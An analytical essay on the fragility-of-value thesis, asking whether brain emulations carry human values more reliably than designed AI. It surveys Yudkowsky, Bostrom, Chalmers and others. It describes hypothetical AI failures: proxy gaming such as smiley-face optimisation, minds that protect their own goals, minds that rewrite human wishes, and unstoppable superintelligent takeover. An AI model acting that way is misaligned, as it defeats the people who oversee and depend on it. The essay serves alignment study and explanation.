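# Value fragility and the claim that only human-derived minds reliably carry human values

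## Emulated minds, designed minds and what it is to have values

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the fragility of value is the thesis that an agent strongly pursuing slightly wrong values will produce a future with little or no worth by the standard of the right ones. Some writers who accept the thesis argue that people could more safely trust great power to a mind copied from a human brain than to a designed one. The copy would start out with human values, they say, whereas engineers would have to put those values into a designed mind and could easily leave some out.

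The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that once there are machines far more intelligent than any human, what happens may depend largely on what those machines value. The result could be bad even if they value nothing wicked. If a system values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, he does not expect humans to survive in the long run. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is more important that AI systems obey the law than that they share human values. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful system with sufficiently different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Concern about where a mind came from relies on something like this reply, because a mind's origin would matter much less if laws and rivals could restrain any mind.

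### Copying a mind and designing one

An emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes a possible way to make one. Technicians would scan a brain's structure in fine detail, probably after preserving it and cutting it into pieces, since most scanning methods cannot image large volumes. Software would then trace the cells and connections in the images and turn them into a model. A computer would run the model, along with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

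Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives input I, moves to its next state by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, whatever goes on inside it. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also f, up to a relabelling of the states. They loosen this definition for real brains because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a program that started out almost identical to a brain would soon diverge from it. They require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would say things the original might well have said, but its words would not match the original's exactly.

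Whole brain emulation is attractive as a way of getting human values into a machine because it requires so little understanding of the mind. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change, and could have both without knowing how the parts produce intelligence. By the same reasoning, nobody would have to define compassion or find it in the scan. The method assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail the builders can replace everything finer with a simplified description. If the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

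Their criterion for successfully emulating an individual brain is that the emulation's activity resembles that of the original more than that of any other brain, and that the emulation retains most of the person's memories and skills. The criterion does not mention values. Because it requires only "most", an emulation could meet it and still lose part of what a woman cares about. That would be odd if her memories and skills survived, but the fragility thesis is about small omissions like this.

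No human emulation exists. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, but this will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, not a copy of anyone's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

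Designed minds, by contrast, already exist. A designed mind is an artificial mind that engineers build or train without copying any individual brain. The large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are the clearest example. Chalmers pointed out that how a mind is made affects how much control its makers have. Programmers who write a system directly may be able to write in its values too, for instance as a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome. If they produce the system through learning, they choose the starting point, the learning procedure and the behaviour to reward, but they do not control the finished state.

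Today's AI systems are trained on enormous quantities of human writing, so the distinction between human and non-human origins is less clear than it looked in 2010. The distinction still holds, because a language model gets whatever values it has through training and not from the wiring of somebody's brain. The term "human-derived mind" covers enhanced humans as well as emulations, and Chalmers likewise groups the two as "human-based AI".

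The words "mind" and "values" do not imply consciousness here. Chalmers uses "values" to mean an AI system's goals, desires and preferences, and he grants that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism when the system is very unlike a person. Still, the working assumption that such systems have values seems hard to do without.

### Wanting things for their own sake

Something has final value for a person who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for a person who wants it for what it will bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the main source of the fragility thesis, calls final values "terminal". He illustrates the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with a person who wants chocolate, knows that the supermarket has some, and pockets the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed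 all the chocolate at the supermarket, the person takes the keys out again, because they had only instrumental value.

One can find the final values behind an ordinary preference by repeatedly asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of regular exercise, which is good because it promotes health. Asked what is good about health, some people will name a further benefit, while others will end the chain by answering that being healthy is simply a good way to be. Philosophers in this tradition mostly want to know what really is good in itself. Writers on AI usually use "final value" to mean whatever an agent in fact wants for its own sake, however pointless or horrible.

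Yudkowsky also puts the distinction into a small calculation. Someone's sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives gets a utility of 1 and the outcome in which she dies gets 0. With penicillin her chance of living is 0.9, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

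Giving penicillin therefore scores 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin itself has no utility in the calculation, so all its value comes from the probabilities. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, that value would disappear, but the agent would still want the sister to live just as much.

This is why the dispute over designed minds is about final values. A capable mind that wants the sister to live can work out that it should want penicillin. If it has no such wish, medical knowledge alone does not seem able to give it one. People would have to supply the wish, and they are not well placed to write out a full list of what they want. Yudkowsky thinks that people do not know their own values, and can discover them only by "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology".

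People's wants at a given moment can also fail to reflect what they care about. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense, Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve for reasons he thinks are good. In fact he is rationalising his hatred of Steve, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. An agent's values on reflection are what it would endorse after learning more, thinking longer and resolving such conflicts. Yudkowsky spoke of what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and he proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on whatever humanity's reflective wishes agree on.

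A weakness of values on reflection is that somebody has to decide which changes to Fred count as reflection and which turn him into a different person. Yudkowsky's partial answer is to track distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the Fred of today. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but he might need years of education to appreciate other conclusions, and he might never comprehend some of them. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to be much slower to act on these more distant conclusions. That seems sensible, but it leaves values on reflection as a rough standard. People on both sides still need that standard when they ask whether a mind has lost its values or only improved them.

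### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent mind to come to good values by itself. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that a mind of almost any ability could in principle want almost anything. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. For example, a superintelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. He allows some weak exceptions. A very simple mind might not be able to hold very complex goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

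The thesis draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics without being moved to act on any of them. Immanuel Kant held the opposing view that a fully rational agent would also be moral. Chalmers pointed out that if Kant was right, and intelligence and rationality go together, an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality, and people could presumably expect the resulting machines to be benign. He leans toward Hume but says he cannot be certain.

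Bostrom tries to avoid having to settle whether full rationality requires good values. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be superb at planning. So even if full rationality requires good values, a machine could have all the planning ability that makes it powerful without being fully rational. To rebut this, a Kantian would have to show that such planning ability cannot exist without moral insight, which is a much stronger claim than Kant's.

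The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a machine any particular goal would be easy in practice. It also does not imply that designed minds are likely to have bad values. Bostrom thought a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but that is a separate judgement about engineering. He made it before large language models existed, and it is probably the part of his case most open to revision.

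The thesis does remove the guarantee that intelligence brings good values, so they have to come from somewhere else. Bostrom names two possible sources. Designers may be competent enough to install the goals they intend, or a digital mind may inherit its motives from a human template, as a high-fidelity emulation might, and perhaps keep some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence. He warns that uploading, running or enhancing the mind could easily corrupt these inherited values.

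### Knowing, holding and keeping values

Much of the argument over copied and designed minds goes wrong because people confuse three questions: whether a mind knows what humans value, whether it holds those values itself, and whether it will keep them.

A mind knows human values if it can predict what people would approve of, be appalled by or regret. Today's language models do this well enough to answer most everyday moral questions sensibly. But a mind can know people's values without sharing them, as a con man does when he uses his knowledge of his victims' values against them.

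Bostrom suggests that a set of motives may belong to an agent only if it is functionally integrated with the agent's decisions, so that it affects what the agent does as well as what the agent can describe. Psychopathy may be a human example of being able to describe values without acting on them. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a paper on psychopathy and moral decisions, discusses the possibility that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but are not motivated enough to act accordingly. Another study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, reports the finding stated in its title.

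The evidence is mixed, though. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated judgments about causing physical harm from judgments about causing distress, and found that psychopathy did affect judgment. It explains the earlier results by arguing that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles. If so, some people may have passed those tests by verbal reasoning, without the feelings that usually accompany it, and their moral knowledge was shallower than it seemed. The same doubt applies to any machine whose answers are the only evidence of its moral knowledge.

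A mind's values can change over time. Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason to protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He calls this goal-content integrity. An agent may still have reason to change its goals, for example to win others' trust or to become more compassionate. Humans often seem unconcerned about keeping their final values the same. Someone who does not especially like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. This changes the parent's values, though hardly anybody would call it a corruption of them. Chalmers adds that good values in one generation of machines do not guarantee good values in the next. In a crisis, a well-meaning system might have to build a powerful successor too quickly to get the successor's values right.

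A working emulation would know and hold whatever values its original did, so the doubts are mostly about whether it would keep them. With a designed mind, the main doubt is whether it would hold human values in the first place. If it did, it might keep them even better than a person would, because Bostrom's reasoning applies better to an agent with definite goals than to people, who are often unsure what their goals are.

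Yudkowsky's story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows what it could mean for something powerful to lack a value. He imagines a device that steers events towards whatever future its user has defined as desirable. The user can press a button if he regrets the result, and the device treats any future in which he does so as extremely bad. A burning beam falls on him before he can reach the button, and this outcome counts as excellent under the definition he gave.

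The central argument in this debate is that human values have many parts, and that a powerful mind lacking even one could bring about a future people would find worthless. Intelligence will not supply the missing part. A mind copied from a human brain has all the parts from the start, while a designed mind has only those its makers managed to give it. On this argument, people can rely only on human-derived minds to carry human values.

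## The case that human values are complex and easily lost

Yudkowsky named the fragility thesis in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay for the blog Overcoming Bias. He claims that the future will be almost worthless unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. He says the claim rests on about three quarters of everything he had posted on the blog. The essay consists mostly of conclusions and examples, and much of the reasoning is in his other writings.

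He would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings unlike us, with pleasures he could not begin to understand, and thinks the future will look like this if things go right. If the future does not inherit human values, he expects something dull, such as a universe that a machine has filled with paperclips because making them is its only goal.

### Three minds with one thing missing

The first mind in the essay has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. Yudkowsky considers this future pointless, however good the experience is, because nothing new ever happens in it.

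Another mind knows which feelings people most enjoy but does not care whether those feelings correspond to anything real. It gives itself the feeling of having made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own experience machine, a reference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user any experience he likes. Valuing novelty would not solve the problem, because the mind could just give itself the feeling of novelty. Yudkowsky finds its future boring and repetitive, even though the mind constantly feels surprised.

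The last example is the reverse, a mind with every human value except the valuing of subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but it is not conscious and has no reason to create anyone who is, so nobody enjoys them. For Yudkowsky, a universe that nobody experiences might as well not exist. He admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible, since consciousness still confuses him.

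These examples appeal to the reader's judgement, and not every reader will agree. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, could accept the second future and perhaps the first.

Yudkowsky also writes that not every loss would be fatal, though more than one possible loss would be. A mind with no taste for chocolate could presumably still make a good future. He came closest to naming the fatal losses in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), posted eleven days earlier. There he picked out sympathy, boredom and consciousness, though he called any such list a fool's errand. He thought that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. He added that if aliens had independently evolved just these few qualities, people might even want to be friends with them. This does not fit easily with the fragility thesis, because the aliens would have inherited nothing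 from human morals. If their civilisation was worth having, detailed inheritance would not be strictly necessary. He could reply that such aliens are very unlikely, but then his thesis is about probabilities and not about what value requires.

### Complexity without fragility, and the reverse

Complexity of value is the claim that what people care about has many parts and cannot be compressed into a short rule. Yudkowsky developed this claim in two 2011 papers, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* and a shorter conference version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. He draws on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and ends with "etc."

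Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, restates the claim as a prediction that Frankena's list will not fit into one page of computer code. Many items on the list have both valuable and worthless forms, which a program would need to tell apart. According to the entry, though, settling the matter requires first settling some metaethics, the theory of what moral claims are about. A hedonist, for instance, would say that most of the list matters only because of the pleasure it brings.

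Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, try to rule out simple theories of what humans value. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce one moral theory to the letter throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each looping through the most pleasant experience possible. If told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it might find it easiest to rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. Most people recoil from all these outcomes, and Muehlhauser and Helm infer that pleasure, at least, cannot be the only thing people value. That inference seems right, though they describe the cases as "intuition pumps".

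The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, finds the same complexity in ordinary shopping. A buyer cares about price, safety, looks, reliability and much else, but could not say whether safety matters twice or three times as much as looks. Since people are also largely unaware of their own values, Heylighen concludes that nobody can program them explicitly, but he thinks language models pick up many of them from human writing. Complexity mainly makes values hard to write down, which is less worrying now than in 2009 because engineers routinely train systems to do things that nobody could write down.

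Complexity does not imply fragility. If a man's happiness is the sum of the pleasure he gets from each of a thousand records, his values are complex, because no short rule would generate the collection, yet he keeps nearly all of the pleasure if he loses one record. A simple value can also be fragile. Someone may want exactly seven stones in a pile, but a helper who thinks he wants eight will make a pile that has no value to him.

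If the worth of a future is a sum, V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, a zero in one place removes only that term, but if it is a product, V = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ, a single zero makes the whole thing zero. Yudkowsky does not put it this way, but he in effect claims that at least a few parts of human values behave like factors in a product.

His own comparison in the 2011 paper is with a telephone number. The wiki page *One wrong number problem* quotes his remark that a caller who gets one of the ten digits wrong will not necessarily reach someone "90% similar" to him. The comparison illustrates only fragility, since ten digits are hardly complex. Only the examples of the incomplete minds give a reason to think that human values are like telephone numbers and not like record collections.

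*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* points out that complex values need not produce a complex future. A mind might be able to satisfy all but one of its wants with few resources, and it would then devote the rest to the last one. So even a mind that inherited human values in full could make a rather monotonous universe.

### How people came to want so many things

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why humans have so many values. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene, but people do not care about that. Nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and people now use condoms without feeling that they have missed the point of sex. A creature that cared only about reproduction would eat because it had worked out that it needed food to have offspring, and it would give up sweets as soon as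 they became a hindrance.

Animals had brains for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences, so evolution did not produce a creature whose only goal is to reproduce. An animal cannot foresee that sugar eaten in autumn will become fat, which will get it through the winter to mate in spring, but it can find apples tasty. Selection built up separate rewards for eating, mating, helping siblings, forming alliances and finding things out, because each of these tended to go with reproduction at the time. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding.

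Heylighen gives a similar account, in which an animal that spits out a bitter berry is using taste as a stand-in for the poisoning that might have killed it.

If this is right, there is no reason to expect a simple formula to explain human motives. But how those motives evolved is weaker evidence about what people would value on reflection. Hatred of outsiders probably evolved in much the same way, and many people would be glad to lose it. So the fact that a desire evolved does not show that a future without it would be worse.

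### Why other minds might never get bored

Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not feel boredom, even though boredom presumably evolved in humans because it was useful. Every agent that learns has to choose between exploiting the best option it has found and exploring in case there is a better one. Boredom pushes people to explore, but Yudkowsky says it is only one way of exploring and not the most efficient.

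Faced with the same choice, Yudkowsky says, a machine that wanted only paperclips would at first put a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. It would search less as searching turned up less, and eventually it would just repeat the best method it knew. It would explore only to make more paperclips, whereas people have come to value novelty for its own sake and go on wanting new things even when they expect no further benefit. He thinks the vast majority of possible goal-maximising minds would not share that value.

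Cognitive science offers some support for this. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that information-seeking is so basic to learning that it may have acquired a value of its own, and that boredom is the unpleasant feeling that comes when an activity yields no information. But this may have happened "through evolution or development". If development alone is enough, a designed mind that learned in a sufficiently varied world might come to value novelty too, and Yudkowsky's case would be weaker.

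His account of the paperclip machine also assumes that the search for better methods mostly ends. A mind with inventive rivals could not safely stop exploring, but it would explore in order to win, which might not lead to any music or games.

Human boredom is also more specific than the word suggests. People do not get bored with breathing or thinking, but they would get bored with playing one level of a video game forever, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly. Yudkowsky suggests that people should want novelty at a middle level, above basic processes like breathing and below very general ones like learning from evidence. Roughly, an activity is novel if people can still learn something from it.

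He then imagines aliens for whom a slightly different shade does make it a new game. They get bored, but to a human most of their civilisation would seem to be doing the same thing over and over. This case bears on an objection by Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, that the examples in *Value is Fragile* remove a component of human values entirely, while a real mistake might only distort one. The aliens' boredom is only distorted, and Yudkowsky still thinks most of what people would want from the future is gone.

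Some humans may not value novelty in his sense. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* wrote that plenty of people seem happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that they want a new car mainly for the status.

### Metamorals and the idea of improvement

People sometimes change their morals and regard the change as an improvement. A man brought up to despise foreigners, for example, might get to know a few, realise he cannot justify treating them worse than his neighbours, and stop despising them. He would have given up one value because it conflicted with a standard of fairness he also held, and that standard is one of his metamorals.

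Yudkowsky uses the idea to answer the objection that holding the future to human values is narrow-minded because other minds may develop better ones. He replies that a change can only be for the better by some criterion of improvement, and that this criterion is physically present in human brains and nowhere else. Without it, values could still change, but he calls the result "moral noise". He adds that wanting to give strange minds a chance is itself a human value, and that only some humans have it. A paperclip maximiser would do whatever led to the most paperclips, without wondering whether it was being narrow-minded.

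*No Universally Compelling Arguments* gives a reason to doubt that such a machine could be argued into better values. Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a trillion bits or less could specify. A claim that all of them share some property has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. He concludes that for any argument, however convincing people find it, at least one possible mind would not accept it. This seems hard to deny, but like the orthogonality thesis, it is only about which minds are possible.

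If Yudkowsky is right about metamorals, losing them would be worse than losing most ordinary values. A mind with a faulty value but sound metamorals might notice the fault and correct it, as the man in the example did, whereas a mind without the relevant metamorals would see nothing to correct. A mind could therefore start out with some of its morals wrong and still end up with good ones, provided it had the right metamorals and did nothing irreversible in the meantime.

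The claim that the criterion exists only in human brains is more doubtful. Some philosophers think moral truths hold regardless of what anyone believes, though if Hume was right, a mind could know them and not care. People have also written down an enormous amount of moral argument, including arguments about how to revise one's morals. Language models learn from this writing, though a model that has learned these standards may not adopt them as its own.

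### How a small error could become a large one

Most people's values are slightly wrong by someone else's standards, and this rarely ruins anything. A doctor who cares slightly too little about her patients' dignity is still well worth having. Defenders of the fragility thesis therefore have to explain why small errors would do so much more harm in a powerful machine. They usually point to optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely an agent searches for the outcome that scores highest by its values.

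The case starts with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Heylighen gives the example of teachers who try to raise students' test scores instead of their understanding. The scores are a proxy, something similar to the real goal that people pursue in its place.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when an agent pushes a proxy to such extremes that the proxy no longer matches the true values. People trust a proxy because it has matched what they want in ordinary situations. An agent that searches very hard for a high score will leave those situations, because the highest scores are probably somewhere nobody has checked whether the proxy still matches what people want. The agent can cause this failure just by being good at finding high scores, without cheating or misunderstanding anything.

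The standard illustration comes from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. In everyday life a smile is a decent sign of happiness, but Yudkowsky objected, as he recounts in *Magical Categories*, that a superintelligence with these values would cover the galaxy in tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition good enough not to be fooled by them. He had a point, since today's models can easily tell smiley faces from happy people. But a better recogniser is still a proxy, and a stronger search might find an unforeseen way to satisfy it.

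The same mechanism explains why a missing value does so much damage. An agent that does not care about variety will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in something else, and a very powerful agent will find nearly every opportunity to do so, many more than a weak one would. The mind without boredom ends up with a single experience because any change would mean switching to the second-best one, and it has no reason to accept even a tiny loss of quality. Even when worth is a sum of separate parts, the damage can be large if the missing part can go far below zero, as it can with suffering.

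None of this makes disaster certain. Sometimes the extreme of the proxy is also good by the true values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found in a mathematical model that how much error people can tolerate depends on the shape of their values (*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*). An agent with the same flawed values may also do little harm if it does not push for extremes or if others can stop it.

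### The argument in numbered steps

Yudkowsky never set the argument out as a list of premises, but a fair reconstruction might run as follows.

1. Human values have many parts, and no short rule captures them. (Empirical, given some account of what counts as a person's values.)
2. A few of those parts are such that losing any one of them would leave a future with almost no worth by human standards, even if the rest were intact. (Conceptual, in that people test it by judging imagined cases.)
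3. Intelligence alone does not give a mind a final value that it lacks. (Conceptual.)
4. A mind that lacks one of the crucial values will not behave as if it had it merely because doing so is useful. (Conceptual for a mind without rivals, empirical for minds that have to compete.)
5. A mind that searches hard enough for the best outcome by its own values will sacrifice the things it does not value. (Conceptual, if those things cost it anything.)
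6. Some future mind will search that hard, and nobody will be able to stop it. (Empirical.)
7. Without detailed inheritance from human morals and metamorals, that mind will very probably lack at least one of the crucial values. (Empirical.)
8. So without such inheritance, the future will very probably contain almost nothing of worth. (Conclusion.)

The third premise is probably the safest, because most people who reject the conclusion can still accept this premise. The sixth would fail if power remained spread among many minds that could check one another. The strength of the second depends on how the reader reacts to the three examples.

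The seventh does not follow from the first two. They imply that a mind chosen at random would be very unlikely to have all the right parts, but nobody chooses minds at random. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, similarly points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people were trying to build them. People who try to build a mind with human values may also succeed, although they may not be able to fail many times and try again, as aeroplane builders could.

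Even if all seven premises are true, the conclusion does not favour copied minds over designed ones. It requires that a mind inherit from human values but leaves open how. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes the problem as solvable, though not simply, and recommends that a machine learn human values in detail and use them as a basis for further reflection. He did not conclude that people should copy brains. The fragility of values favours emulations only if copying a brain passes on the crucial values more reliably than teaching them does.

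## The case that a mind copied from a human keeps those values by default

The basic reason for thinking that copying a brain passes on human values more reliably than teaching them does is that nobody needs to know what the values are to copy them. Suppose an engineer wanted a machine to have the values of a particular nurse. To design the machine, the engineer would have to find out what the nurse cares about and get each of those things into the program. Copying the nurse would only require reproducing her brain accurately, and the copy would then have her values along with her memories and habits.

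The advantage grows with the number of values that matter. Suppose twenty parts of human values are crucial, and designers have an independent 95% chance of getting each one right. Their chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An emulation avoids this compounding risk because its values are copied together, and a copy good enough to preserve one is probably good enough to preserve the others. The numbers are invented, and real mistakes would not be independent. The calculation also assumes that designers install values one at a time. Training a language model on human writing is more like copying, since the model takes in many values at once without anyone listing them, though it may learn about those values without adopting them.

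Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that designers would first have to discover how to give a machine any chosen values, and then specify human values in a form the machine could understand. An emulation needs neither step. Eth asks how anyone would explicitly specify fairness or happiness, and calls this "prima facie a Herculean task". He mentions that a machine might instead learn values by watching people and getting their feedback, but he worries that the supply of both would be limited.

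### Human-based AI

Chalmers makes a more cautious case for human-based AI. He expects emulations and enhanced humans to have the same basic values as the people they came from, but thinks their other values may change with their circumstances. For example, a woman who wants to stay alive may come to care more about the safety of emulations once she is one. If she cares about it only as a means to her own survival, her final values haven't changed. But if emulations came to care more about one another and less about people with bodies, those people could lose a great deal even though no basic value had changed.

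Human values are also imperfect, since people want some things that on reflection they would rather not want. Chalmers expects human-based AI to inherit these imperfections, but notes that they are at least ones "that we understand well". A designed mind might have unfamiliar faults. If it wanted human wishes to come true, it might change the wishes to make them easier to satisfy. If it wanted for itself the things that humans want, it might compete with humans for them. An emulation could also compete with people, since it might want money and status as much as its original did, but people have long experience of rivals like that.

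One of his maxims is "Human-based AI first (if possible)". He thought it unrealistic to deter all other AI research. Designed minds have come first, and even optimistic estimates put the first human emulation in the 2040s. He recommended human-based AI mainly because it served human self-interest, but he thought one could make a moral case either for enhancing humans or for creating an objectively better species. Yudkowsky would presumably ask by whose standard the new species was better.

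### Human minds as close neighbours

Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster". The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because we compare them with other people. Their brains had the same layers of cortex, the same types of neuron and the same neurotransmitters. An intelligent alien would be further from this cluster, but it would probably still care about food, injury and its offspring, and perhaps its reputation, because it had evolved. A designed mind need not care about any of these.

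He treats inheritance from a human template as a way to predict what a superintelligent machine would want. As long as an emulation was a faithful copy and its values stayed intact, people could roughly predict what it would do without any theory of motivation, much as they predict what their colleagues will do.

This is a good reason to think that copied minds would start out close to us, but a weak reason to think that designed minds would start out far away, because a model trained on human writing may be much closer to us than a machine that counts sand. Bostrom also notes that small-looking differences between brains can have profound effects. A kind man's brain and a cruel man's brain might look alike under a microscope, so an imperfect copy of the kind man could be clearly human but no longer kind.

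In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". She compared designing a powerful AI that would leave human life intact to threading a needle, but said of emulations, "They have our values." She admitted that this has downsides, and showed a picture of soldiers marching. But she said people could prepare safeguards for emulations before the technology arrived, because they know roughly what humans are like.

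Salamon expected emulations to design more powerful AI, and she thought they would probably do it more safely than ordinary humans. She did not propose leaving the future to the emulations themselves. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of their own time to work on safety. On this plan, the emulations' values matter mostly because they affect how carefully the emulations build the more powerful AI.

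### Whether a working emulation must have the right motives

Shulman has argued that emulation is nearly all-or-nothing. A company in a hurry to build a designed mind can skimp on safety and still get a powerful machine, but if it skimps on copying a brain, it will more likely get something that does not work. An emulation that works at all should therefore have motives fairly close to the original's, and commercial pressure would push its makers towards accuracy. Shulman allowed that they might still accept some brain damage in their emulations to save time, but he thought this would do less harm than skimping on safety in a designed mind.

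The claim depends on abilities and motives failing together when a copy is flawed. There is some reason to expect this, since the brain does not store a person's goals separately, where a scanner could miss them. But psychopathic people can often plan, talk and hold down a job, so at least some of what makes people care about one another can be missing while the rest works. A buyer would quickly notice if an emulated accountant could no longer add, but might take much longer to notice if she no longer minded hurting people.

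A weaker version of the claim survives this objection. A designer who forgets about boredom leaves it out entirely, whereas many copying errors would be scattered across the brain and might make the copy slightly worse at everything. Eth expects minor mistakes to be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances, and adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about diagnosing antisocial tendencies. He also thinks one bad emulation would be less dangerous than one bad designed mind, because the world already had seven billion people with human-level intelligence and none had taken it over. This argument is weaker if the emulation runs a thousand times faster than a person or makes thousands of copies of itself.

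### How much of the brain to copy

Some copying errors would be systematic. Electron microscopes show the shapes of synapses, the junctions between brain cells, but cannot distinguish receptor proteins that look the same. If one of those receptors mattered for affection and the scan did not record it, every synapse that used it could be wrong in the same way, an error similar to a designer's omission.

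An emulation would also have to stay accurate over time. Most existing brain models hold the connections between cells fixed. A human emulation built this way might respond much as the person would for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form lasting memories. It could answer questions about her values as she would have, but it could not use her metamorals to come to see that one of those values was mistaken. To avoid this, builders would have to reproduce brain changes that take hours or days, which scientists understand much less well than the fast electrical signals.

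A copy of a human mind does not have to be perfect, because only a few values are crucial. But nobody knows which features of a brain carry those values, so cautious builders would have to copy nearly everything. Emulation is attractive because builders do not have to understand human values, but they would need to understand them fairly well to know what they could safely leave out.

### Minds that are only partly brain-like

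Engineers could borrow ideas from the brain without copying any person's brain. As Eth reports, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this would be more dangerous than emulating a brain or designing a mind from scratch. AI modelled loosely on the brain would be messy, so its designers would struggle to give it the values they chose. It would also lack the compassion and other safeguards that a copy of a particular person would bring.

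Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve of safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier without yet having human values. Safety rises steeply only near the end, where designs are close enough to an actual brain to have those values. The curve illustrates the argument and is not based on data.

Engineers who borrow from the brain may get its intelligence long before its compassion, if one view of the brain is right. On this view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning procedure, so scientists who worked it out in one area would understand most of it everywhere. Innate drives, including those behind loneliness and compassion, depend instead on perhaps a few thousand small groups of cells that each do something different. Scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate describing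 them all would take centuries.

Research on emulation could then be dangerous, because researchers would have many partial successes before a complete one, and AI developers could borrow from each. Salamon also pointed out that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation. Researchers who could not measure some process in the brain might train a program to take its place. They would probably train it until the emulation worked, which is easier to check than whether the emulation still had the person's values. Each such program would make the emulation partly a designed mind.

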